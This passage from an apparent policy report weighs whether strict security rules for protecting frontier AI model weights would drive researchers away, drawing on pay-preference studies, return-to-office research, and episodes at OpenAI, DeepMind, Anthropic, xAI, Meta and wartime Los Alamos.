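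Protecting only the weights would still burden some researchers heavily. Those who train models, adjust them afterwards, or work on mechanistic interpretability (the study of how a model works internally) need systems with direct access to the weights. The draft standard puts all of these systems inside the enclaves, where nobody can write code interactively. Interpretability researchers would probably suffer more than most, because they often work by running a quick analysis, looking at the result and changing the code. A company that protected only its weights would still have some very unhappy researchers, but few enough that it could make special arrangements for them.

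### Rules about who may do the work

Some security rules exclude people from a job even if they would accept all the other rules. At SL5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would limit certain insights to people within a single country's clearance system, such as cleared Americans, with no routine sharing with foreign staff.

A clearance rule could affect a large group of researchers. MacroPolo, which tracks where AI researchers study and work, found that 38 percent of those who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences took their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier, according to Just Security. But this figure and the estimate that 70 percent of leading US-based researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated both describe where people come from or studied, while clearance depends largely on citizenship. Some of these researchers have since become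 American citizens, and others are Americans who studied abroad. The share that a clearance rule would exclude is therefore smaller than 70 percent, but outsiders cannot say by how much because the companies do not publish the nationalities of their staff.

A brief example began on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its new models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) linked the order to reports that officials had found ways around the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended access for everyone outside the company, and its foreign employees lost access too. *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (ABC News, 2026)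 reported that a group of cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the order, arguing that it could help America's adversaries.

The department lifted the order on 30 June. The order lasted eighteen days, too short to show whether excluded staff would have left, and it came from the government, not from a company tightening its own security. But it showed how quickly a nationality rule can cut researchers off from the models they work on. Just Security also cites a report in The Information that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of American AI companies from frontier models, but dropped the idea after the industry objected.

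Just Security recommends risk-based vetting. Most staff would need only a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists. People who query unreleased models or test them for dangerous biological or cyber abilities would have their foreign contacts checked more closely. The strictest vetting would apply to the few who could move weights or switch off a model's safeguards. Aerospace and semiconductor companies have handled foreign employees in roughly this way for decades, under export rules that treat showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague as an export to that colleague's country.

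A company acting alone would struggle to run the most thorough background checks. In California, where most frontier developers have their headquarters, an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate a candidate must describe the inquiry, get the candidate's written permission and let them get a copy of the report. One witness told the US Senate that this can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence at all, because nobody wants to give a counterintelligence assessment to the person it describes. Thiergart and colleagues also leave open how a company should screen non-US citizens to an equivalent standard.

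Even with graduated vetting, some jobs would need an export licence for each foreign employee, who would have to stay away from the controlled work while the application was pending. Under the separate rules for military technology, the government's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals. According to Just Security, companies will probably have to keep Chinese nationals out of some weapons-related tests, but don't need to keep them away from frontier models in general.

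## How researchers weigh pay, mission and working conditions

From SL4 upwards, strict security makes researchers' lives worse, but the talent argument holds only if they dislike the rules enough to leave. Economists measure how much workers dislike a working condition by how much pay they will give up to avoid it. No published study appears to have done this for security rules. The nearest evidence is about publishing research and working from home, both of which SL4 would restrict.

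### What a compensating differential measures

Economists use the term "compensating differential" loosely. In *The Price of Silence*, a summary of their research on scientists' pay, Sauermann and Roach reserve it for the premium that employers pay in the market for an unpleasant condition. They call the extra pay that an individual asks for the "required wage premium". In the comparison of North and South, *c* was a required wage premium.

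The average premium researchers would require to work under strict security rules can be far from the premium an employer has to pay, because the employer does not need to hire everyone. Suppose five researchers could do a job under strict rules. Two don't mind the rules, and the other three would want an extra $20,000, $80,000 and $400,000 a year, so the average required premium is $100,000. A company that needs any three of the five can hire them for an extra $20,000 each, or less in total if it negotiates individually. A company that needs all five must pay the last one an extra $400,000. Its total extra cost is $2 million a year if it pays everyone the same premium, or $500,000 if it negotiates individually.

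Knowing how much its staff dislike strict rules on average gives a company little idea of how much the rules will harm it. It also needs to know how much that dislike varies, and whether the people who dislike the rules most are the ones it can't replace.

### Putting a price on a working condition

Comparing pay in jobs with and without a given working condition is a poor way to measure how much workers value that condition. Mas and Pallais (2017) tried this in *Valuing Alternative Work Arrangements*, using a US government survey of about 27,000 workers. People with a formal arrangement to work from home earned about 10 percent more than otherwise similar people, and those whose hours changed from week to week earned about 8 percent less. Taken literally, the second result would mean that workers accept lower pay in order to have irregular hours. More likely, the workers whom employers value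 most get both higher pay and better conditions, and the survey can't fully measure what makes them valuable.

*How much does it cost to be a scientist?* (2016) found that academic scientists earned 28 percent less than industrial ones, but that the gap shrank to 13 percent after adjusting for personal characteristics and for who chooses which career. Differences between the people accounted for more than half of the raw gap, which therefore overstates how much pay scientists give up by working in academia.

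Comparing job offers made to the same person avoids much of this problem. The economist Scott Stern did this in 2004 with postdoctoral biologists, many of whom had several offers before they accepted one. Among offers to the same biologist, the jobs that gave more room for science, including the freedom to publish, paid less. The result depended on this within-person comparison, and it held when he left out academic jobs. People with several offers are a select group, but this makes them a useful sample for the talent argument, because they are the people a company would worry about losing.

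In a choice experiment, investigators write the job descriptions, set the pay difference at random and see which job people pick. Because the pay difference is random, workers' ability can't distort the result. The jobs may be imaginary, though, and some people don't read carefully. Simpler surveys ask for the lowest salary a person would accept. This gives a figure for each individual, including the extreme cases, but people may misstate it. Cullen, Pakzad-Hurson and Perez-Truglia (2025) point out in *Home Sweet Home* that a worker who admits to accepting less may fear that an employer will use the answer to justify paying less.

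### The freedom to publish

The best figures on how much researchers value publishing come from surveys of young scientists. Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept in industrial research jobs that differed only in how much they could publish. A significant share cared little about being able to publish, and some seemed to regard it as a burden.

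In a sample of over 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates, Sauermann and Roach (*Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, 2014) found that some would refuse to give up publishing at almost any price. But among the candidates most likely to go into industrial research, more than a third would give it up for no extra pay.

PhD students who prefer industry differ from their classmates before they are hired. Roach and Sauermann (2010), in *A taste for science?*, surveyed over 400 PhD students about their "taste for science", which included their desire for independence, publications and peer recognition. Students who preferred industry had a weaker taste for science and cared more about salary and access to resources. This self-selection is probably stronger among researchers at frontier developers, who took jobs at companies that keep their most valuable methods secret. A rule that the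 company must review their papers therefore takes away something many of them had already given up. If strict security consisted only of publication review, the second premise of the talent argument would be weak for most staff.

Limits on publishing would matter more to the best researchers. Sauermann and Roach found that candidates who rated their own ability highly, and those from top institutions, asked for more money to stop publishing. In an earlier version, *Not All Scientists Pay to Be Scientists*, Sauermann and Roach (2011) wrote that the ablest scientists cost a company no less than others if it lets them publish, and more if it doesn't. A firm can therefore keep its secrets cheaply by hiring people who care little about publishing, but it may end up with a less able workforce.

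Self-rated ability is a weak measure, since confident people may ask for more of everything. But *Taste for Science, Academic Boundary Spanning and Inventive Performance* found supporting evidence in people's actual output. It matched a survey of industrial scientists and engineers with their patents. Those motivated by intellectual challenge, independence and contributing to society produced more novel and more influential patents. Strict security would reduce researchers' independence more than their pay or prestige, so it may affect inventive researchers most.

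Sauermann and Roach write that firms are unlikely to recruit top scientists without offering them the chance to publish. AI looks like an exception. Frontier developers have hired many of the best-known people in the field while keeping their best methods secret. They offered very high pay and computing power that few universities can match, which may have been enough. For security, this may mean that able researchers will accept secrecy if the rest of the offer is good, though reviewing and approving someone's papers is much less intrusive than reading their messages.

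Scientists also publish for different reasons, which affect whether money can make up for not publishing. The 2011 paper lists advancing science and moving to a higher-paying job among them. A researcher who publishes to get a higher-paying job later should accept a better salary now instead, but one who publishes to contribute to science may not see money as a substitute.

### Working from home

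At SL4, staff can connect to sensitive work only from approved office locations. Mas and Pallais measured how much pay ordinary workers would give up to avoid a similar restriction. While recruiting for a real call centre, they advertised telephone interviewing jobs in 68 American metropolitan areas. When they applied, about 7,000 people chose between a standard nine-to-five office job and a randomly selected alternative, with a random difference in wages.

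Mas and Pallais found that the average applicant would give up 8 percent of pay to work from home and 20 percent to avoid a schedule set by the employer at short notice. Almost 40 percent would refuse a job with such a schedule even if it paid 25 percent more. Most applicants cared very little about choosing their own hours, but a minority cared a great deal. Checks in the application showed that about a quarter of applicants weren't paying attention, and Mas and Pallais corrected for this.

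AI researchers earn many times more than these call-centre applicants. Cullen and colleagues studied people much more like AI researchers. Between May 2023 and December 2024, they collected the job options of 1,396 US technology workers through levels.fyi, a website where such workers compare pay. Each person had at least two options, which could include staying in their current job. The average offer was worth $239,000 a year, and the popular employers included Google, Meta and Apple.

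They assumed that each worker picks the option with the highest overall value, and estimated how much weight people put on the logarithm of pay and how much on remote work, fully or partly. Call these weights *b* and *r*. A worker is indifferent between an office job and a remote job that pays a fraction *s* less when

*b* ln(1 − *s*) + *r* = 0, so that *s* = 1 − e^(−*r*/*b*)

With *b* = 1.239 and *r* = 0.367, *s* is 25.6 percent, or about $61,000 on the average offer. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 10.5 to 40.7 percent. The study's published abstract gives the sample as over 3,000 employees, but that seems to be the number of job options. Cullen and colleagues list 3,351 job options for the same 1,396 people in their appendix.

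Remote work was not randomly assigned to these offers. Better employers might offer it more often, so the estimate might partly measure the quality of the employer. Cullen and colleagues controlled for the employer's rating on the review site Glassdoor, the local cost of living and other details, and the estimate barely changed. Survey estimates are lower, mostly 5 to 10 percent for workers in general and 15.8 percent for IT workers earning more than $150,000. For well-paid technical staff, a fair guess is that remote work is worth 15 to 25 percent of pay.

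People valued partly remote work almost as highly as fully remote work, so most of the value lies in being allowed to work from home at all, which SL4 would prevent for sensitive work. Senior workers may value remote work more. When Cullen and colleagues split the sample by experience, their estimates implied that workers with at least six years' experience would give up about 41 percent of their pay for remote work, compared with 16 percent for the rest. This difference would support the talent argument, but it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24).

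Cullen and colleagues compared remote and in-person staff at the same company with the same job title, location and experience, in 4,352 such groups, and found that the remote staff earned 1.1 percent more. This is surprising if workers will give up a quarter of their salary for remote work, because in-person jobs should then pay much more. Perhaps companies haven't yet adjusted their pay, or perhaps they combine remote work with high salaries to attract the people they most want. Strict security might likewise not raise salaries much, even if researchers dislike it on average, because an employer could hire the people who mind it least. The employer could still have fewer candidates to choose from.

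### From stand-ins to security rules

| Rule at SL4 | Nearest condition with a price | Price | Main weakness of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sensitive work from home | Remote work, for US technology workers | About 25% of pay | Researchers who already spend the week in the office would lose less |
| Review of papers before publication | Giving up publishing, for PhD candidates | Nothing for over a third of those heading for industry, almost no price high enough for others | A review still lets some papers through |
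| Approval for foreign travel, searches, reporting relationships | Hours set by the employer at short notice, for call-centre applicants | 20% of pay | The people and the burden are both different |

These figures shouldn't be added up to conclude that SL4 costs 45 percent of salary, because they come from different people, and someone who has already accepted a job in a guarded office may not mind a travel form much. The percentages also may not carry over to the highest salaries. Cullen and colleagues use the logarithm of pay, and so assume that people on $200,000 and on $2 million would give up the same share of it. Nobody has checked this for the researchers frontier developers compete for.

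These studies apply least well to surveillance, because none of them put a monetary value on anything like having a security team read one's messages. Some researchers may stop noticing the monitoring within a month, as many office workers have with monitored email, while others may find it the one rule they can't tolerate.

The uneven spread of preferences probably does carry over to AI researchers. The studies that looked beyond the average all found that many people hardly cared about the working condition in question and a minority cared a great deal. The talent argument therefore depends on that minority overlapping with the people a company can't spare, and the evidence on this is mixed. Sauermann and Roach found that abler scientists wanted more pay to give up publishing, while Mas and Pallais found no detectable link between applicants' choices and either their education or their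 score on a cognitive test. The first result deserves more weight because it comes from people more like AI researchers, but publishing helps a strong researcher's career more than a weak one's. Strong researchers have no such obvious reason to mind a bag search more than their colleagues do.

### What AI researchers say they want

Surveys of AI researchers are few and mostly old. *Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey sent in the autumn of 2019 to 3,030 people who had published at two leading AI conferences, of whom 524 replied. Ninety-one percent of respondents said professional opportunities would influence a move to another country, and majorities also named lifestyle and culture, the political climate, and personal relations. Researchers might weigh these factors quite differently when choosing between employers in the same city.

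In one survey, PhD students at top American AI universities most often rated growth opportunities, colleagues, research interests, technical challenges and location as extremely important in a job. Strict security would leave some of these unchanged. The technical challenges at a company running SL4 would be as hard as before, and more interesting if the company had the best models. But compartmentalization would reduce what researchers learn from colleagues and how broadly they develop, and secure sites far from cities would be less attractive locations. Salary is not on the list, but the survey predates the recent bidding for AI talent, and students may be reluctant to put money first.

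The one recent survey, *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), asked 129 computer science students in Canada and the United States about ethics and pay in their job searches. Most of these students won't become AI researchers. The survey found that 65 percent had applied to at least one of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Applying takes little effort, and only 29 of the students who were in their final year or had just graduated were in the United States, so this is almost no evidence of what anyone would give up for a principle.

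Salaries at organisations that test or regulate AI give a rough idea of what people accept for work they believe in. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) lists base pay for senior technical posts at $52,000 to $109,000 in the EU's AI Office and $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK AI Security Institute. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, offers research engineers and similar staff $200,000 to $340,000. The average technology worker in Cullen and colleagues' sample had offers worth $239,000, including bonuses and shares, and leading AI researchers get far more. So some capable people take large pay cuts for a mission. But advertised pay doesn't show who applied or what other options they had, and some of these posts may go to people who had no offer from a frontier developer. Salaries are also lower in London and Brussels than in California.

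Individual moves are no better as evidence. If Fortune was right to doubt that money drew Shazeer and Jumper away from Google, that is a reason to doubt that a company could get its senior staff to accept strict rules just by paying them more. The fifth researcher in the example above might refuse those rules at any salary.

### Can strictness attract people?

The evidence so far covers what researchers lose under strict rules, but some people argue that a company that takes safety seriously will find it easier to hire. The best-known advocate of this view is Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in 2025. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025, he described a "race to the top", in which a company's reputation for responsibility helps it recruit and so forces its competitors to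 become more responsible too. He argued that a company can often gain large safety benefits for a small "tax" on its competitiveness.

Karnofsky told his interviewer that he was not neutral. He is married to Anthropic's president and co-founder, which gives him a large financial stake in the company, and its reputation for responsibility is part of its appeal to recruits. He gave no figures on hiring, but he was in a good position to see why people joined, and he acknowledged a limit to his claim that someone promoting the company would have left out. If Anthropic dropped out of the race or slowed down, he said, rivals would think "this is even good for our recruiting", because people who want to be at the frontier and win would go to them instead.

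On that view, acting responsibly helps a company attract researchers as long as it doesn't slow the company much. Better filters against misuse meet that condition because most staff never notice them, but SL4 is less likely to. Karnofsky, who was helping Anthropic plan its security, said that many of the downsides of security take the form of lost productivity. If strict rules slowed the company noticeably, they would use up the advantage that he thought allowed it to act responsibly.

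People who care about safety also don't necessarily want to work under strict security. Someone might join Anthropic to study whether models deceive their users, and then resent having to ask permission for a trip to see family abroad. The more relevant group is the researchers who, according to Harris and Harris, pressed their bosses for better security. They have a high *v* in the terms used for North and South.

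Researchers attracted by strict security would be hard to spot by counting moves between companies. A researcher at South moves to North only if *v* is greater than *c* plus the moving cost *k*. A new PhD has almost no moving cost and will choose North over an equal offer from South whenever *v* exceeds *c*. If strictness attracts anyone, the effect should appear first among new recruits, while North's losses would appear among senior staff whose shares have vested. North could therefore gain people while losing know-how.

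Cullen and colleagues found that the average technology worker would give up about 21 percent of pay to work for an employer rated one point higher on Glassdoor's five-point scale, nearly as much as for remote work. If staff were proud of a company's security, a higher rating might offset part of the disadvantage that strict security creates in hiring. But staff could equally tire of the rules and rate the company lower, which would add to the disadvantage.

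Karnofsky's mechanism probably works better at some companies than at others. He believes that much of the talent building more capable models is there out of concern for safety. If so, those people are likely to cluster at companies with a reputation like Anthropic's, and a company whose staff came mainly for the money or the technical problems could not expect the same goodwill.

### Rules with a reason

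People may also accept a rule more readily if they know what it is for. The closest evidence is a survey about projects, not rules. In *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"*, a 2020 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Aiken, Kagan and Page asked American AI professionals how they felt about working on projects funded by the Department of Defense. Of the 140 who answered the main question, 38 percent felt positive, nearly 40 percent were neutral and fewer than a quarter felt negative.

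The survey included an experiment that varied whether a hypothetical project was for humanitarian relief, office administration or the battlefield. People were more willing to work on the humanitarian project than on either of the others. Administrative software harms nobody, so their preference for the humanitarian project over the administrative one suggests that a good purpose makes people more willing, and that they are not only avoiding harm.

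Only 4 percent of the roughly 4,000 people approached took part in the survey, and Aiken and colleagues call their results a first step. CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* compares them with another survey and reports the same broad picture, with most technology workers willing to do defence work and their views depending on its use. Events at Google are also consistent with this. In 2018 thousands of its employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a military contract for recognising objects in images, but only a few resigned in protest.

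If purpose affects how employees see rules as it does projects, explaining a rule should reduce the extra pay they want for accepting it, but only in part. A travel restriction has a practical burden, such as a missed wedding, whatever the reason for it. It may also cause resentment, because the employee takes it for distrust or bureaucracy, and a good explanation can reduce that. Mas and Pallais offer a hint that the practical burden matters more. Their applicants disliked employer-set schedules mainly because they didn't want to work evenings and weekends, not because the hours were unpredictable. Explaining the business need for those hours would not have removed that objection.

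It also matters who explains a security measure. AI professionals in the CSET survey trusted their own employers and universities most to develop AI in the public interest, and only a minority trusted the US government or military to do so. A researcher might accept a background check from an employer who wants to keep a dangerous model out of the wrong hands, but object to the same check if an intelligence agency requested it. For a researcher born in China, an explanation that focuses on Chinese spies could make the security measure harder to accept.

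Strict security is also hard to explain to staff, because compartmentalization hides from most of them what the rules protect, and managers can rarely point to a theft that the rules prevented. Researchers would have to take the purpose largely on trust, and that trust might fade after a few years of bag searches without incident.

An investigator could quite easily test how AI researchers weigh security rules against pay by borrowing Mas and Pallais's method. Researchers would choose between pairs of jobs that differ in pay and in one security rule, and a random half would also get a short explanation of the rule. Their choices would show how much extra pay they want on average to accept the rule, how much that varies between people, and whether the explanation makes any difference. A frontier developer could run this test on its own job applicants, but they might hide their objections to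 look reliable, so someone outside the company would probably get franker answers.

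## What happened when employers tightened their rules

People do not always do what they say in surveys, so a better test of whether researchers mind strict security enough to leave is what staff did when an employer tightened its rules. The ideal case would be a real North and South, but no developer has claimed to have reached SL4. The nearest substitutes are milder changes at AI companies, orders to return to the office, and older episodes in which scientists worked under state secrecy. In each case, the number of resignations means little unless we also know what else changed at the time and whether staff had a comparable employer to go to.

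### Closed projects at OpenAI

Among frontier developers, OpenAI's tightening of its rules is the best documented. The Financial Times described it in July 2025, and several outlets summarised the report. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, staff could work only on projects they were specifically cleared for, a practice the company calls "tenting". While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, only people inside the tent could discuss it with the team. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the tents separated code and data as well as conversations, and that the company had introduced fingerprint scans. McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* reports that OpenAI also kept some of its technology on computers that are never connected to the internet. On RAND's scale, these measures are mostly SL3, though the offline computers are part of SL4.

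According to McKay, a few OpenAI staff found the early rules almost impossible to work with, and SiliconANGLE reported a complaint that people had access either to everything or to nothing. OpenAI later loosened the rules. None of these reports connects a resignation to them.

Any link between tighter security and departures would be hard to see. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* reports that OpenAI began tightening security in 2024 and sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025, so there is no single date from which to count departures. In June and July 2025, Meta also hired at least seven OpenAI researchers for a new laboratory, with very large pay offers. OpenAI's researchers clearly had other options, but offers like these would have tempted them under any security rules.

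Later departures had other explanations. The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) reported that Jerry Tworek, who led the company's work on reasoning models, left in January 2026 after seven years. People close to him said that the leadership had rejected his requests for more computing power and staff. Another former senior employee complained that anyone outside the main projects felt like a second-class citizen. These sources were willing to criticise OpenAI but didn't mention secrecy, which is some evidence that it didn't cause the departures. However, the article was about the company's focus on ChatGPT, so its reporters had probably asked about that rather than secrecy.

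### Papers at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind is the clearest case of researchers leaving partly because of a secrecy rule. The Financial Times reported in April 2025, in *DeepMind slows down research releases to keep competitive edge in AI race*, that the company had tightened its review of papers and introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. According to the newspaper, the new process contributed to some departures, and a former researcher said that being unable to publish was a career killer.

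This fits the surveys of PhD students, in which a minority would refuse to give up publishing for almost any amount of money. The article relied on anonymous sources and gave no number of departures. DeepMind was also changing in other ways. Google had merged it with another research group, Google Brain, in 2023 and turned it towards products. One former scientist complained about that shift as well.

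Researchers who left to publish did not necessarily go to a competitor, because the other leading companies also keep their best methods secret. A university would suit them better, although it could not offer the same computing power. This weakens the talent argument a little, because the company still loses the researcher but its rivals gain less.

### Anthropic, from ASL-3 to the delay

Anthropic adopted its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its *Activating ASL-3 Protections* describes more than 100 controls. Two people must approve any access to model weights, staff computers run only approved programs, and engineers follow stricter procedures when they change important systems. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights.

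No complaints or resignations over these rules have become public. This is weak evidence against the talent argument, because few departures would be expected here even if the argument were right. Most of the controls apply to people who handle weights or install software, and none affects employees' private lives.

By April 2026, Anthropic employees with unvested shares also had far more to lose by leaving than they had a year earlier. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* noted that month that investors trading Anthropic's shares privately valued the company at $1 trillion. Retention would therefore probably have looked good even if employees had hated the rules. In the terms used for North and South, *k* rose at the same time as *c*.

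In November 2026, Anthropic delayed its next model for at least six weeks by holding back pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei, who gave the security of the weights and the quality of the model's alignment as the main reasons. He called the delay very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

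Some of the measures around the delay change researchers' work more than the delay itself does. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from the teams that build and run its models, to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Johnson reported that Anthropic had also restricted its employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its controls. Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts*, described a project to replace outside software with code written in-house.

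For a researcher who joined to train large models, an indefinite transfer to security work may be a bigger change than a bag search. If strictness drives capable people out of Anthropic, some of those 100 should be among the first to leave. By 5 December 2026 there were no reports of such departures, but the announcement was only five days old. Two other changes will affect any count of departures over the next year. OpenAI has taken a similar step with its own next model, by Deutscher's account, so staff annoyed by the delay could not avoid it by moving there. And Anthropic's shares began trading publicly in November. Employees of newly listed companies can usually sell their shares only after some months, and many leave once they can.

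The resignations from Anthropic that became public were by people who thought the company was too reckless rather than too strict. Several prominent safety researchers broke with it in 2026, and some of them argued that it had pushed the industry towards letting AI build its own successors. Nolan names one former employee, Jacob Coxon, who resigned over safety concerns and spoke at a protest outside its headquarters. The people who left may have had no view on security rules, but their departures show that a company can lose staff by being too lax.

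Amodei, like Karnofsky, thinks responsible practices attract recruits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic had recruited joined because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He gives no figures and does not say whether security was ever the practice in question. Feedback from candidates could also work against strict security, if those who chose a rival told Anthropic that its travel rules had put them off.

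### Monitoring at xAI and Meta

The preference studies do not measure how much workers mind surveillance, so two attempts to monitor staff at AI companies are useful evidence, although neither was a security measure. In July 2025 xAI told the "tutors" who train its chatbot, Grok, to install Hubstaff, a program that tracks what is on the screen. Those who did not yet have a company machine were to install it on their own laptops by 11 July. People Matters' *Elon Musk's xAI pushes staff to install surveillance software on personal laptops* reported internal protests and at least one resignation. According to The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk Puts His AI Company's Employees Under Surveillance*, the company then partly relented and let tutors delay installing it.

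One tutor's resignation is weak evidence of how researchers would react, since tutors are paid far less. Later departures are no guide to the laptop order's effect either, because xAI was changing so much. The company laid off about 500 of its tutors two months afterwards. Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026) reported that half of the founders had left by February 2026, along with the general counsel and chief financial officer. There is no sign that the laptop order, which did not apply to those executives, contributed to their departures.

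Meta's programme covered many more people. In April 2026 it began recording the keystrokes, mouse movements and occasional screen images of employees in the United States to train AI to use computers. When someone asked how to opt out, the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, replied that nobody could opt out on a company laptop. Platformer reported that in the same week Meta confirmed layoffs of about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce.

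Employees objected. The Next Web (2026) described flyers, a petition and a union drive among British staff, though it described the campaign as small for a company of Meta's size. More than 1,800 people, or about 2 percent of the workforce before the layoffs, eventually signed the petition, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). They worried that the software would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card numbers, and some feared they were training their replacements.

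In June Meta made a concession, letting staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and apply for a full exemption, according to The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked*. This did not satisfy the petitioners. Then a Meta engineer discovered that people across the company could see the collected data, including private conversations. Meta suspended the programme on about 22 June, when *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (Washenko, 2026) reported it. If the programme returns, participation will be optional.

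There is almost no evidence on whether employees left because of the tool. Quartz (2026) quoted a recently departed employee who criticised it, but did not report that it was the reason for leaving. The layoffs would hide any resignations over the tool. They also put thousands of people on the job market, so an ordinary engineer had a poor chance of finding a comparable job, though a leading AI researcher would have found one easily.

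Meta's mistake matters for SL4, where a security team would combine building logs with the content of staff communications. A store of everyone's messages is itself worth stealing. Employees who object for that reason are making a security argument that a company would have to answer.

Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) distinguishes between leaving an organisation that gets worse and complaining in the hope of changing it. At OpenAI, xAI and Meta people mostly complained, and all three companies softened their rules to some degree. The low number of known departures may therefore mean that staff didn't mind enough to leave, or that the employer backed down before they had to decide. A company aiming at SL4 would have less room to back down, because SL4 would require some of the rules its staff disliked.

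### Orders to return to the office

Economists have measured departures much more carefully after companies ordered staff back to the office. SL4 would end sensitive work from home, and that is the part of it that most resembles an ordinary workplace rule. Three studies bear on senior staff. *Return to Office and the Tenure Distribution* (Van Dijcke, Gunsilius and Wright, 2024) covers Microsoft, Apple and SpaceX. *Return to Office Mandates and Brain Drain* (Ding, Jin and colleagues, 2024) covers large listed companies. *Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance* (Bloom, Han and Liang, 2024) reports an experiment at Trip.com, a Chinese travel company.

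| Study | Sample | Comparison | Senior staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Dijcke and colleagues | Three technology companies, from a database of 260 million résumés | Each company against a weighted mix of similar companies | Their share of the workforce fell by about 5 points at Microsoft, 4 at Apple and 15 at SpaceX |
| Ding, Jin and colleagues | More than 3 million technology and finance workers at S&P 500 companies, from LinkedIn histories | Turnover before and after an order, against companies without one | Turnover rose 14 percent on average, and by more among senior and skilled staff |
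| Bloom and colleagues | 1,612 graduate employees in Shanghai | Random assignment to two days a week at home or none, for six months | Quitting fell by a third with days at home, but not detectably among managers |

Van Dijcke and colleagues estimated what would have happened at each company without the order by building a stand-in from other companies, weighted so that its mix of junior and senior staff matched the real company's before the order. The estimated effect is the gap that opened afterwards between the company and its stand-in. They also found that many of the people who left had joined larger, direct competitors, so staff who disliked the order had comparable employers to move to.

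SpaceX demanded the most time in the office and had the largest fall in its share of senior employees, as one would expect if the rule drove people out. But three companies are too few to establish a pattern, and other events may have contributed to SpaceX's fall. In June 2022 it fired several employees who had circulated an open letter criticising Elon Musk. Microsoft's workforce grew by about 40,000 in the year to June 2022, and hiring many juniors lowers a company's senior share even if nobody leaves. The comparison with similar companies corrects for only part of this effect. Microsoft and Apple both disputed the findings.

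The listed-company study has a much larger sample, but companies do not issue return-to-office orders at random. Ding and Ma (2024), in *Return-to-Office Mandates*, found that S&P 500 companies were more likely to issue them after their shares had performed badly. Good people tend to leave struggling companies anyway, so some of the 14 percent may be due to the companies' troubles rather than the orders. Ding, Jin and colleagues also found that companies took longer to fill vacancies after an order, which suggests that the orders put off recruits as well as existing staff.

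The Trip.com experiment avoids this problem because it assigned people by birthday, which has nothing to do with how the company is doing. People with odd-numbered birthdays could work from home on Wednesdays and Fridays, and the others could not. Quitting fell from about 7 percent to about 5 percent over the six months. The experiment found no detectable effect on managers, which conflicts with the other two studies. Managers may quit too seldom for a change to be detectable in a sample of about 400, or senior staff in a Chinese travel company may have had fewer outside offers than senior engineers at Apple. The experiment also gave people a new freedom, and people may resent losing a freedom more than they value gaining it.

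The effect is modest. If 500 people at a frontier developer have access to sensitive insights and 50 of them leave in a normal year, a 14 percent increase would mean seven more departures. If all 500 were senior researchers and the effect on them were three times as large, 21 more would leave. A company could replace most of these people, but it would struggle if the seven included two of the few dozen who know how its latest method works.

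These figures are small compared with the 25 percent of pay that American technology workers seemed willing to give up for remote work. Both can be true because the difficulty of changing jobs deters many people who would trade salary for days at home. SL4 would add travel approvals, searches and monitoring to the loss of home working, and no study shows how many more people would leave as a result.

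### Physicists at Los Alamos

When Robert Oppenheimer was assembling the secret laboratory at Los Alamos that would design the first atomic bomb, the army planned to commission its scientists as officers, and he agreed. Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher, physicists he wanted to recruit from the radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), objected that military rank and command would ruin the science. Oppenheimer then made the talent argument in a February 1943 letter to James Conant, who supervised the project's science for the government. He warned that unless the laboratory was civilian, it would lose the MIT physicists, and others who had already agreed to come would reconsider.

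The army gave way, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, agreed with Conant that the laboratory would be civilian at first and that the scientists would not become officers before January 1944. That date passed without any of them becoming officers. Bacher's letter accepting his post also served as his resignation, effective the day the army took over. Rabi stayed at MIT and visited as a consultant, though he also had moral doubts about building the bomb.

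The threat was credible because Rabi and Bacher were already doing important war work on radar and could refuse without seeming unpatriotic or giving up anything. But they opposed military authority over science more than secrecy. The security rules remained harsh. AI Frontiers recounts that people at Los Alamos lived on the site, could discuss their work only with close colleagues and had to report contacts outside their normal circles. Bacher and most of the others accepted these rules.

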